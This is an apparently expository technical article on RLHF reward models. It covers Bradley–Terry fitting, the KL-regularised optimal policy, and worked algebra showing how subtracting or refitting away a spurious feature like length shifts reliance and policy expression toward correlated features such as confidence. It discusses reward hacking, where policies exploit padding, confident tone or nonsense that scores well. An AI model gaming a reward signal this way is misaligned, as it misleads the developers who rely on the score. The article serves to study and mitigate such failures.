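# How reward models' reliance on correlated features changes when one spurious feature is removed

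## Reward models, spurious features and what it means to remove one

A reward model is a neural network that gives a response to a prompt a single numerical score for how good it is. Developers train it on comparisons, in which a person or another AI system picks the better of two responses, and then use the scores to train a language model or to choose among its answers. The best-known procedure of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. Its appeal is that people only have to recognise the better of two answers, without writing down what makes an answer good.

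A reward model's learned score only approximates the true reward, which is the quality developers want. The score also rises with attributes that tend to accompany quality, such as length, a confident tone, tidy formatting or agreement with the user. Developers who find such an attribute usually try to remove it. But these attributes are correlated with one another as well as with quality, so removing one may change how the others affect the score or a language model trained on it.

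### From comparisons to a score

Each training example consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses to it. Most reward models connect scores to choices through the Bradley–Terry model, which began, as Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, notes, as a tool for matching players in games:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

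Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, about 73% if $y_1$ scores one point higher, and about 95% if it scores three points higher.

To build the scorer, developers usually take a language model and attach a small linear layer that turns its final hidden state (the network's internal summary of the text) into a single number. They then adjust the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

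$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives this loss step by step and adds that developers mostly make just one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. There is nothing exotic about the statistics: *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

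The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt changes none of the predicted choices, because annotators never compare answers to different prompts. The comparisons therefore determine the score only up to a constant $b(x)$ for each prompt. If an answer to a tax question scores 4 and a poem written for another prompt scores 2, that is no evidence that the tax answer is better. This arbitrary constant matters when measuring what a score depends on.

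### Two ways to use the score

The simpler use is best-of-$N$ sampling. The language model writes $N$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The language model does not change. Only the ranking of responses to the same prompt matters, so doubling all the scores, or changing them in any other way that keeps their order, leads to the same pick.

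The other use is reinforcement learning, which does change the language model. In this setting the model goes by the name of policy, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. In the second, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, typically the model before this stage of training, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over what the policy writes. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Without some constraint like this, training can end in repeated text,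 sudden changes of language or confident nonsense that scores well. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use the KL penalty.

The best policy has a closed form:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. The proof is short. Solve the formula for $r$, substitute the result into the objective, and for each prompt the objective becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*})$. The first part does not depend on $\pi$. The second is largest when the divergence is zero, and that happens only when $\pi = \pi^{*}$.

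The optimum is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and normalised by $Z(x)$. At $\beta = 0.5$, a one-point lead in score makes a response about 7.4 times more likely relative to its rival than it was under the reference policy. The per-prompt constant cancels in $Z(x)$, so it does not affect the optimum. The size of the gaps between scores does, and doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Sun argues that a reward model only needs to get the order of responses right, which is true for best-of-N but not for KL-regularised training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that two reward models that agree on every ranking can still produce different policies under such training.

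The formula only reweights responses the reference policy could already write. If that policy's confident answers are mostly long, promoting confident answers also promotes long ones, regardless of how the score depends on length.

### Features, spurious and partly informative

A feature is a measurable attribute of a response, written $\phi(x,y)$, such as the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), the number of bullet points, or a rating of how sure the answer sounds. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and all the other listed features are fixed. For example, two answers might have the same facts, tone and layout, but one is padded to twice the length. If such padding makes no difference to quality on average, length is spurious, even though longer answers may tend to be better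 in practice.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) defines spurious factors causally, as those with no causal influence on the true reward, and gives length and style as examples. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) want a score with "counterfactual invariance", meaning that it would stay the same if the response were longer or shorter but otherwise unchanged. They acknowledge that such pairs of responses are hard to obtain, since nobody can easily produce a 50-word version of a 100-word answer that is identical in every other respect. Some features can't vary freely even in principle. For example, a three-word reply has no room for ten exclamation marks.

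Length, the running example, usually does not meet the strict definition. An answer may be longer because it covers more of the question, which is a real gain, or because it hedges, flatters or pads. Length is therefore partly informative, meaning that it carries some true information about quality and some that misleads. Under the two-way definition of Lamparth and colleagues, it counts as a relevant feature. This is awkward because most published fixes treat length as one thing and remove the useful part along with the padding.

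*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia et al., 2026) describes two ways that training can pick up a spurious feature. The feature may predict the winner directly, as when chosen responses are longer on average. Or it may have no such average difference, but vary between responses together with the features that do matter, and so help predict the winner. This second mechanism is called leakage. The analysis concerns direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but the logistic loss is the same as in reward modeling. Both mechanisms are properties of the distribution that the pairs come from, so collecting more pairs from the same source does not remove them.

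### Correlation, reliance and expression

People say that a reward model "likes length" and may mean any of three things.

The raw correlation between length and reward is the easiest measure to compute, because it only requires scoring many responses and checking whether the longer ones score higher. However, it mixes the effect of length with the effects of everything correlated with length.

A reward model's reliance on a feature is that feature's weight in a linear regression. Given a list of features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ and a set of prompts and responses, the regression finds the weights $g_1, \dots, g_K$ that make $g_1\phi_1 + \dots + g_K\phi_K$ the closest linear approximation to the score, in mean squared error. The reliance on feature $i$ is $g_i$, the amount the approximated score rises per unit of that feature when the others are held fixed. Developers test a reward model on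 a fixed set called the audit distribution. Reliance is relative to that set and to the list of features, and a real reward model, which is not linear, can have a different reliance on other data.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, measured such weights on open-source reward models. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark 19 features in Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 response pairs and regressed the scores on those marks. Before training on that dataset, a harmless entry scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one with the other features equal. Afterwards, it scored 2.09 points higher. The same training reduced the weight on eloquence, which the dataset was not supposed to teach, from 1.40 to 0.81, so training can change the weights on features it does not target. Regression cannot separate the effects of two features that nearly always occur together, so Revel and colleagues dropped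 any feature that the others predicted too well.

Lamparth and colleagues also gave each prompt its own constant in the regression, which corresponds to the free $b(x)$. They did this by subtracting each prompt's average from both the score and the features before fitting the weights. Suppose hard questions get longer answers and the score is also higher on hard questions. Without these constants, a regression over all the responses would find a reliance on length that no policy can act on, since a policy only chooses among responses to the same prompt.

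The remaining quantity, expression, is the average level of a feature in the policy's responses after the policy has been optimised against the reward. Those responses form the policy-induced distribution, which can be quite different from the audit distribution.

A small example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose a score equals expressed confidence alone, and confidence and length are both measured in standard deviations from their averages. The two features have a correlation of 0.6 on the audit distribution.

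- The correlation of length with the score is 0.6, because the score simply is confidence.
- The reliance on length is 0. With confidence held fixed, extra length adds nothing.
- The expression of length depends on the reference policy. For normally distributed features and a linear score, the closed form in Lamparth and colleagues puts the trained policy's average length at $\rho/\beta$, where $\rho$ is the correlation of length and confidence in the reference policy's answers. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.6$, answers end up 1.2 standard deviations longer. If the reference policy's confident answers tend instead to be short, say $\rho = -0.3$, they end up 0.6 standard deviations shorter.

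So the same score can correlate positively with length, have no reliance on it, and lead to a policy that writes shorter answers. A developer who wants to "remove length" here has to choose between removing the reliance and removing the correlation, and may not notice the choice. The reliance is already zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. Fitting the score on length alone and subtracting $0.6 \times$ length brings the correlation to zero, but the resulting score has a reliance of $-0.6$, so it penalises long answers. With the second reference policy, answers would then be 1.8 standard deviations shorter.

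### Ways to remove a feature

The targeted feature is the spurious feature that a developer sets out to remove, and the other spurious features are off-target. Published methods for removing a feature fall into roughly five types.

- Subtract a fitted term: estimate the reliance $g_i$ on the audit distribution and use $r - g_i\phi_i$ as the new score, or subtract a fitted curve where a straight line is too crude.
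- Delete a direction in the hidden state: find the direction along which the network's internal representation varies with the feature, and project it out before the last layer computes the score.
- Balance or augment the data: even out the feature between chosen and rejected responses, or add pairs like the "ties" of Moya and colleagues, which match in substance, differ in the spurious feature and count each response as the winner half the time.
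- Change the training objective: Wang and colleagues, for instance, sort responses into bins by length and add a penalty whenever the distribution of scores differs from bin to bin.
- Penalise the feature during reinforcement learning: leave the reward model alone and deduct, say, a fixed amount for every hundred tokens from the signal that the policy trains on.

These methods differ in whether the reward model can readjust. Subtraction removes a feature's estimated contribution from a finished reward without retraining the reward model. A length penalty is much the same, except that the developer picks the coefficient by hand. Using new data or a new objective means refitting the reward model, which learns all its weights again and can rely on other features in place of length. Either way, the policy then trains on a changed reward, and its answers can shift in features that nobody tried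 to change.

If a developer removes length by one of these methods, does the score's dependence on confidence, formatting and agreement rise, fall or stay the same? Does the amount of each in the policy's answers change in the same way?

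## A reward with three features, worked by hand

Three features are enough to answer both questions on paper. Let $f_1$ be an answer's length, $f_2$ its expressed confidence and $f_3$ its quality, each measured in standard deviations from its average. The score is

$$r = a f_1 + b f_2 + w f_3,$$

and the true reward is quality alone. Length and confidence are therefore both spurious by construction, which real length usually isn't. The developer targets length, and confidence is off-target. Length has a correlation of $\rho_{12}$ with confidence and $\rho_{13}$ with quality, while confidence and quality are uncorrelated. The covariance matrix of the features, $\Sigma$, therefore has ones on its diagonal, $\rho_{12}$ and $\rho_{13}$ where length meets the other two, and zero where confidence meets quality.

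The correlations must satisfy $\rho_{12}^2 + \rho_{13}^2 < 1$, because length cannot be strongly correlated with two features that are uncorrelated with each other. Lamparth and colleagues use the same reward in an appendix to work out how subtraction affects a policy. Extending their calculation to refitting requires only ordinary regression, and refitting behaves quite differently from subtraction.

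### Subtraction leaves the other weights alone

Least squares sets the reliances $g$ so that the residual $r - g^\top f$ is uncorrelated with every feature, which means $\Sigma g = \mathrm{Cov}(f, r)$. Since $r$ is linear in the features, $\mathrm{Cov}(f, r) = \Sigma (a, b, w)^\top$, so $g = (a, b, w)$.

Subtracting $a f_1$ from the score leaves $b f_2 + w f_3$, and the same calculation now gives weights of $(0, b, w)$. Regression weights are linear in the score being regressed, so the subtraction lowers the first weight by $a$ and leaves the others unchanged. This holds whatever the correlations between the features, and even if the score is not linear in them.

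A developer who repeats the audit on the same data will thus find no reliance on length and the same reliance as before on the other features. The algebra guarantees this result, so it is not evidence that the mitigation worked.

### Refitting hands the weight on

Suppose instead that the developer hides length and trains the reward model again. The annotators' choices still follow $a f_1 + b f_2 + w f_3$, because hiding length from the model does not change what the annotators liked. Treat training for now as a least-squares fit of $b' f_2 + w' f_3$ to that score. The leftover must be uncorrelated with both remaining features, and since these are uncorrelated with each other, each weight has its own equation:

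$$b' = \mathrm{Cov}(f_2, r) = b + a\rho_{12}, \qquad w' = \mathrm{Cov}(f_3, r) = w + a\rho_{13}.$$

This is the omitted-variable formula from econometrics. If confident answers tend to be long, confidence helps predict the length that annotators reward, so it takes on part of length's weight. Quality also takes on part of that weight, for the same reason.

Reliance on confidence grows in size when $|b + a\rho_{12}| > |b|$, which is always true if $a\rho_{12}$ has the same sign as $b$. If the signs differ, increasing $|a\rho_{12}|$ shrinks the weight to zero and then reverses its sign, and the weight exceeds its original size only when $|a\rho_{12}| > 2|b|$. For example, with $a = 1$ and $\rho_{12} = -0.5$, a weight of 1 on confidence drops to 0.5, but a weight of 0.2 becomes $-0.3$, so the refitted model penalises confidence more strongly than the old one rewarded it. If the old weight was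 zero, any correlation creates a new reliance.

With more features, split them into the removed ones, $T$, and the kept ones, $K$, and let $c$ be the weights. The equations for the kept features read $\Sigma_{KK}\, c_K' = \Sigma_{KK}\, c_K + \Sigma_{KT}\, c_T$, so

$$c_K' = c_K + \Sigma_{KK}^{-1}\Sigma_{KT}\, c_T.$$

The matrix $\Sigma_{KK}^{-1}\Sigma_{KT}$ contains the coefficients from regressing each removed feature on all the kept ones together. These partial regression coefficients decide who inherits the weight, and they can differ in sign from the pairwise correlations. If confidence and quality have a correlation $\rho_{23}$, the three-feature case becomes

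$$b' = b + a\,\frac{\rho_{12} - \rho_{13}\rho_{23}}{1 - \rho_{23}^2}.$$

With $\rho_{12} = 0.2$, $\rho_{13} = 0.6$ and $\rho_{23} = 0.5$, the fraction is about $-0.13$. Confident answers are longer on average, but only because they are better. Among answers of equal quality, the confident ones are slightly shorter, so the weight on confidence falls. If $\rho_{12}$ is zero instead, the weight falls by $0.4a$, even though confidence and length are uncorrelated. Someone using the pairwise correlations that people usually plot would wrongly expect the weight to rise in the first case and stay the same in the second.

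### What the policy does

The optimised policy multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Suppose the features of the reference policy's answers are normally distributed with covariance $\Sigma$, and the score has weights $c$. Multiplying the densities adds the exponents, and completing the square gives

$$-\tfrac{1}{2} f^\top \Sigma^{-1} f + \tfrac{1}{\beta} c^\top f = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(f - \Sigma c/\beta\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(f - \Sigma c/\beta\big) + \text{constant}.$$

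The result is again a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, but its mean has moved from zero to $\Sigma c/\beta$. The mean of feature $f_i$ is now $\mathrm{Cov}(f_i, r)/\beta$, so how strongly a feature is expressed depends on its total covariance with the score, which includes contributions from correlated features as well as from its own weight.

Before any mitigation, the mean of confidence is $(b + a\rho_{12})/\beta$. After subtraction it is $b/\beta$. The drift is therefore

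$$\Delta_2 = -\frac{a\rho_{12}}{\beta}, \qquad \text{and for quality} \qquad \Delta_3 = -\frac{a\rho_{13}}{\beta}.$$

This has the opposite sign to the change in the refitted weight, $+a\rho_{12}$. If confident answers are long, a score that rewards length also makes the policy more confident, and subtracting the length term removes that side effect. If confident answers are short, rewarding length makes the policy less confident, so subtracting the length term raises its confidence.

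Refitting does not change the expression of the kept features, provided the reference policy's answers have the same covariance as the training data. The normal equations require the residual $r - r'$ to be uncorrelated with every kept feature, so each of those features has the same covariance with the new score $r'$ as with the old one. The policy's means are those covariances divided by $\beta$. Only length's mean changes, falling by $a(1 - \rho_{12}^2 - \rho_{13}^2)/\beta$, compared with $a/\beta$ under subtraction. The expression in brackets is the share of length's variance that confidence and quality do not explain. If they explained all of it, the refitted model would reproduce the old scores exactly without using length, and the policy would not change.

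Here are the numbers for $a = b = w = 1$, $\rho_{13} = 0.3$ and $\beta = 4$, in standard deviations from the reference policy's average.

| $\rho_{12}$ | Reward | Weights on length, confidence, quality | Mean length | Mean confidence | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Original | 1, 1, 1 | 0.450 | 0.375 | 0.325 |
| 0.5 | Subtraction | 0, 1, 1 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | Refitting | 0, 1.5, 1.3 | 0.285 | 0.375 | 0.325 |
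| −0.5 | Original | 1, 1, 1 | 0.200 | 0.125 | 0.325 |
| −0.5 | Subtraction | 0, 1, 1 | −0.050 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| −0.5 | Refitting | 0, 0.5, 1.3 | 0.035 | 0.125 | 0.325 |

At $\rho_{12} = 0.5$, refitting raises the weight on confidence by half, but the policy is no more confident than before, because the extra weight only replaces the increase that confidence used to get through its correlation with length. At $\rho_{12} = -0.5$, subtraction doubles the policy's confidence without changing the weight on confidence. In both cases, someone who looked only at the weights would worry about the wrong method.

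The protection that refitting gives depends on length and confidence having the same correlation in the reference policy's answers as in the training data. Let $\sigma_{12}$ be their correlation in the reference policy's answers, with the other correlations as in the training data. Refitting then changes the mean of confidence by $a(\rho_{12} - \sigma_{12})/\beta$. Suppose confident answers tend to be long in the training data ($\rho_{12} = 0.5$) but short in the reference policy's answers ($\sigma_{12} = -0.5$). Refitting then triples the mean confidence, from 0.125 under the original reward to 0.375. Such a mismatch can easily arise if the comparisons came from other models' answers.

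### The signs, and what to call the outcomes

For positive $a$, $b$ and $w$, the signs depend only on how length correlates with the other feature. The table covers confidence, but the same rules apply to quality with $\rho_{13}$ and $w$.

| | $\rho_{12} > 0$ | $\rho_{12} = 0$ | $\rho_{12} < 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight after subtraction | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Weight after refitting | rises | unchanged | falls, and may turn negative |
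| Expression after subtraction | falls | unchanged | rises |
| Expression after refitting, covariance as in training | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

Lamparth and colleagues classify mitigations by whether true reward rises and whether any off-target spurious feature drifts. They call the result bias substitution if one drifts and true reward does not improve, and overcorrection if true reward falls and none drifts. In the three-feature model, subtraction improves quality exactly when $\rho_{13} < 0$, meaning the push for length was lowering quality. When $\rho_{13} > 0$, subtraction lowers quality, and $\rho_{12}$ determines whether the result counts as substitution or overcorrection.

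The definition of bias substitution is slightly broader than the name suggests. At $\rho_{12} = 0.5$, subtraction makes the policy's responses both shorter and less confident. This still counts as bias substitution because confidence changed and quality fell. One bias replaces another in the ordinary sense only when $\rho_{12}$ is negative, so that confidence rises as length falls, as in the reinforcement-learning experiment of Lamparth and colleagues. The relevant correlations are those under the reference policy, which may differ from those in the audit data. Lamparth and colleagues use this possible difference to prove that no score computed on audit data alone can distinguish the outcomes.

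### Logistic training shrinks what remains

Reward models train on choices with a logistic loss, which adds an effect that least squares does not have. If annotators care a lot about length, a model with access to length can predict many of their choices with near certainty. Without it, the same choices look more random, so the model makes all its remaining weights smaller to move its predictions towards 50%. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility, and it occurs even if the omitted feature is unrelated to the others.

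Schuster, Twisk and colleagues (2021) explain noncollapsibility through variances in *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression*. In linear regression, adding a predictor moves variance from the unexplained part to the explained part, and the total stays the same. A logistic model has a fixed unexplained variance of 3.29, so adding a predictor increases the total and stretches the scale on which all the coefficients are measured. Omitting a predictor compresses that scale, sometimes severely. *Making apples from oranges*, an article on medical statistics, gives an example in which a randomly assigned treatment multiplies the odds of an outcome by 10, and a covariate spread evenly from −10 to 10 also enters the log-odds. Omitting the covariate reduces the treatment's odds ratio to only about 1.6, even though there is no confounding.

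In the three-feature example, the shrinkage is milder. If the two answers in each pair are independent draws with normally distributed features, then at $\rho_{12} = 0.5$ a logistic refit without length multiplies both least-squares weights by about 0.825. The weight on confidence is then 1.24 instead of 1.5, and the weight on quality is 1.07 instead of 1.3. Their ratio and every ranking stay the same. But the policy's mean confidence is about 0.31 rather than 0.375, so the claim that refitting leaves expression unchanged is true only if we ignore this shrinkage.

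There is good evidence for the effect in language-model data. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that judge pairs of answers. Many of these judges favour whichever answer comes first. A Bradley–Terry model with no term for position then underestimates how strongly a judge's choices respond to quality. Near equal quality, with both orders equally common, the fitted slope is the true slope times $1 - D^2$, where $D$ is the judge's probability of picking the first of two equally good answers minus the probability of picking the second. If those probabilities are 90% and 10%, $D = 0.8$ and the fitted slope is only 36% of the true slope. The slope shrinks because averaging two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions gives a curve that is flatter in the middle.

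To test this on real judges, Liu and colleagues estimated position effects on 594 prompts, then fitted each judge's slope on 198 others, with and without the position term. Llama-4-Scout's slope was 0.36 without the term and 0.67 with it. Across the 15 judges for which they could form a ratio, the logarithms of observed and predicted shrinkage correlated at 0.99. The comparisons included judgments with both orders of the same pair, so balancing the data does not remove the shrinkage. Balancing length between chosen and rejected answers should likewise leave the shrinkage that length causes.

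In another of their examples, the better answer comes first in only 40% of comparisons, and a true slope of 1 is estimated as 0.528. That figure combines shrinkage with ordinary omitted-variable bias, since position and quality are now correlated. Schuster and colleagues simulated 1,372 combinations of effect sizes and sample sizes and found that the two effects can reinforce each other or cancel, so the raw change in a coefficient may overstate or understate the confounding. This makes it hard to interpret changes in a reward model's weights between two logistic fits. If the weight on confidence drops by a fifth after length is removed, the drop may reflect a real change in what the model relies on, or just the compressed scale. Comparing ratios of weights is safer, at least when all the weights shrink by about the same factor.

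### Removal also changes the strength of optimisation

Subtraction changes the size of the scores as well. Their mean square is $c^\top \Sigma c$, and taking out $a f_1$ changes it by

$$-a\,(a + 2b\rho_{12} + 2w\rho_{13}).$$

This affects the policy as a change in $\beta$ would. In the normal example, the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the reference is $c^\top\Sigma c/(2\beta^2)$. With $\rho_{12} = 0.5$, it drops from 0.144 to 0.0625 after subtraction. Part of the fall in confidence and quality therefore comes from the policy moving less far from the reference.

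Lamparth and colleagues separate the two effects by multiplying the mitigated score by a constant $\alpha$ that restores its original root mean square. Without the correction, subtraction at $\beta$ amounts to the corrected mitigation at $\alpha\beta$. In the example $\alpha$ is 1.52, so the effective penalty rises from 4 to about 6.1. Applying the correction changes the verdict:

- At $\rho_{12} = 0.5$, mean quality is 0.379 after corrected subtraction. It was 0.325 originally and 0.250 after plain subtraction. Confidence hardly moves, going from 0.375 to 0.379.
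- At $\rho_{12} = -0.5$, quality still falls, from 0.325 to 0.285, while confidence more than doubles, from 0.125 to 0.285.

So subtraction did harm in the positive case only because it weakened optimisation, and it would help if a developer tuned $\beta$ to reach the same divergence as before. In the negative case, subtraction still does harm at equal divergence. Matching the divergence also matters for refitting. The refitted reward with $\rho_{12} = 0.5$ then gives a mean confidence of 0.405 and a mean quality of 0.351, both higher than under the original.

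Subtracting length can also increase the mean square of the score. In an example from Lamparth and colleagues, with $a = 0.5$, $b = w = 1$, $\rho_{12} = -0.6$ and $\rho_{13} = -0.4$, length partly cancels the other two features, so subtracting it raises the mean square from 1.25 to 2. At the same nominal $\beta$, the policy then optimises as if $\beta$ were about 21% lower. A least-squares refit can never increase the mean square, because a projection is never larger than what it projects.

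Many reinforcement-learning implementations rescale rewards during training by their current standard deviation. This undoes some of the effect, but the standard deviation comes from the policy's changing answers rather than the audit set. Lamparth and colleagues therefore want developers to report both the spread of rewards during training and their size on the audit data.

### A curved reward makes the estimate depend on the audit data

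So far the audit has always recovered the true weights, because a linear fit to a linear score is exact on any data. Real reward models are not linear. Lamparth and colleagues therefore add a curved term,

$$r = a f_1 + b f_2 + w f_3 + \gamma f_1^2, \qquad \gamma > 0,$$

and let the audit answers have an average length $m$ that differs from the reference policy's average of zero. The curve slopes downwards on the left and upwards on the right, so a straight-line fit depends on where the audit answers lie. With an intercept in the regression, the estimated reliance on length is $a + 2\gamma m$. The basic definition of Lamparth and colleagues has no intercept, which gives

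$$g_1 = a + \gamma\left[2m + \frac{(m - m^3)\,s}{1 + m^2 s}\right], \qquad s = \frac{1}{1 - \rho_{12}^2 - \rho_{13}^2}.$$

For $a = \gamma = 1$, $\rho_{12} = 0.3$ and $\rho_{13} = 0.2$, this is zero near $m = -0.35$ and negative to the left of it. (With an intercept the sign changes at $-0.5$.) The developer subtracts $g_1 f_1$, leaving the curved part in place, and the confidence of the policy drifts by

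$$\Delta_2 = -\frac{g_1\rho_{12}}{\beta}\cdot\frac{1}{1 - 2\gamma/\beta}.$$

The same formula holds for quality, with $\rho_{13}$ as the correlation. Curvature magnifies the drift but doesn't change its sign, which depends on $g_1$ and the correlation. If $2\gamma \geq \beta$, no optimal policy exists, because the reward for extreme lengths grows faster than the reference policy's tails shrink.

Lamparth and colleagues checked the formulas by simulation. For each of eight settings, they generated 100,000 preference comparisons, fitted a Bradley–Terry model, applied the subtraction and calculated the resulting drifts. They repeated this 50 times. All weights were 1 and $\beta$ was 4. The table gives the predicted value first, then the simulated one.

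| $\rho_{12}$ | $\rho_{13}$ | $\gamma$ | Audit mean $m$ | Estimated reliance on length | Drift in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 / 0 | 0.1563 / 0.1563 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.000 | −0.1563 / −0.1566 | 0.0938 / 0.0940 | Success with drift |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.000 | −0.1563 / −0.1563 | 0 / 0 | Bias substitution, neutral |
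| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.000 | −0.1563 / −0.1558 | −0.0938 / −0.0935 | Bias substitution, harmful |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 / 0 | −0.1563 / −0.1563 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | No effect |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −1.5 | −1.399 | 0.2099 / 0.2102 | 0.1399 / 0.1401 | Success with drift |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.000 | −0.1500 / −0.1496 | −0.1000 / −0.0997 | Bias substitution, harmful |

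The close agreement confirms little beyond the algebra, because the fitted model included the squared term and so had the right form from the start. The last two rows have the same reward, reference policy and $\beta$, and differ only in the answers used for the audit. With short audit answers, the estimated reliance on length is $-1.4$, so removing it adds 1.4 to the weight on length. The policy's mean length then rises by about 0.7 standard deviations, although the mitigation was supposed to reduce it. True reward rises because length is correlated with quality in this example.

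### If the labels never rewarded the removed feature

The omitted-variable formula includes a factor $a$, the weight that length has in annotators' choices. If the choices depend on quality alone, then $a = b = 0$, and with unlimited data, refitting without length transfers no weight from length to the remaining features. Two theoretical results about this kind of situation seem to reach opposite conclusions.

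Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, propose having a language model write grading criteria for each prompt before it scores the answers. In an appendix they ask whether several spurious features, each useless alone, might add up to a good predictor of the true reward. If each one is independent of the true reward $R$, the answer for linear combinations is no:

$$\mathrm{Cov}\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i S_i,\; R\Big) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \mathrm{Cov}(S_i, R) = 0.$$

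The best linear predictor is then the constant $\mathbb{E}[R]$, and its error is the full variance of $R$. Gupta and colleagues also assume that the features are independent of one another, but the calculation doesn't need this.

The result requires every feature to be uncorrelated with quality. In the three-feature example with $\rho_{12} = 0.5$, length alone explains 9% of the variance in quality, and confidence alone explains none. Together they explain 12%, because confidence predicts some of the variation in length that is unrelated to quality, and a regression can subtract it. The result also applies only to linear predictors, since a neural network can learn from combinations of features that are uninformative individually. For example, if the reward is 1 when two fair coin flips match and 0 otherwise, each flip is independent of the reward, but the pair determines it completely.

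A reward model predicts annotators' choices, not the true reward. If annotators like length, then $b' = b + a\rho_{12}$ holds even when length and confidence are both independent of quality. The proposition rules out spurious features jointly revealing quality, but removing one can still shift weight to another that is correlated with it.

In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) find that removing a spurious feature has side effects even when the labels depend only on core features. They study linear regression without noise and with fewer training examples than features. The label is $y = \theta^\top z$, where $z$ holds the core features, and the spurious feature is another combination of them, $s = v^\top z$, so it adds no information about $y$. Many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and the model uses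 the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is roughly the solution that gradient descent tends to find.

Their smallest example has $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$, a spurious feature $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$, and a single training example with $z = (1, 0)$, so that $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Without $s$, the model puts a weight of 2 on $z_1$ and none on $z_2$, which is 0 in the training example. With $s$, it puts a weight of 1 on $z_1$ and 1 on $s$, which fits the example with a smaller sum of squared weights ($1^2 + 1^2 < 2^2$). Because $s$ contains $\alpha z_2$, this gives $z_2$ an implicit weight of $\alpha$. The correct weight is 2, and any $\alpha$ between 0 and 4 is closer to 2 than 0 is, so removing $s$ makes predictions worse for those values.

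The general condition follows the same logic. Both models are right in the directions that the training data covers. Let $z_\perp$ be the part of a test input that lies outside them, and $k$ the weight on $s$. The model without $s$ misses $\theta^\top z_\perp$ entirely, while the model with $s$ misses $\theta^\top z_\perp - k\, v^\top z_\perp$. Expanding the squares shows that, for positive $k$, removal increases the error exactly when

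$$k < \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[(\theta^\top z_\perp)(v^\top z_\perp)]}{\mathbb{E}[(v^\top z_\perp)^2]}.$$

The spurious feature helps if its relation to the label in the unseen directions resembles the one in the training data. This depends on the test inputs, so removing the same feature can help on one group of inputs and hurt on another. Khani and Liang also prove that even with balanced data, where $s$ and $y$ are independent in both training and test, removal can help or hurt depending on the core features.

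An example with two spurious features closely parallels refitting. Let $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3$, $s_1 = z_1 - 3z_2$ and $s_2 = z_1 - 3z_3$, again with one training example, $z = (1, 0, 0)$. The weights on $z_1$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ must sum to 2, and the smallest-norm solution gives each a weight of 2/3. When $s_2$ is removed, the remaining two get 1 each. The weight on $s_1$ rises by half, although the labels never depended on either spurious feature separately from the core ones. The model's implicit weight on $z_2$ worsens from $-2$ to $-3$, while its weight on $z_3$ improves from $-2$ to 0. The correct weight is 2 for both. So a reward model's reliance can shift for lack of data as well as because of what annotators like, and only the second cause persists however many comparisons the developer collects.

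Khani and Liang tested the theory on small classifiers with 500 or 1,000 labelled examples. One classifier predicted whether celebrities in photographs wore lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. Removing the earrings feature lowered overall accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. Accuracy rose from 33.3% to 59.1% for people with earrings but no lipstick, and fell from 95.0% to 84.1% for people with both. Average accuracy also fell by about one percentage point on comments labelled for toxicity, and by 0.6 points on pairs of handwritten digits, where the gap narrowed as the training set grew.

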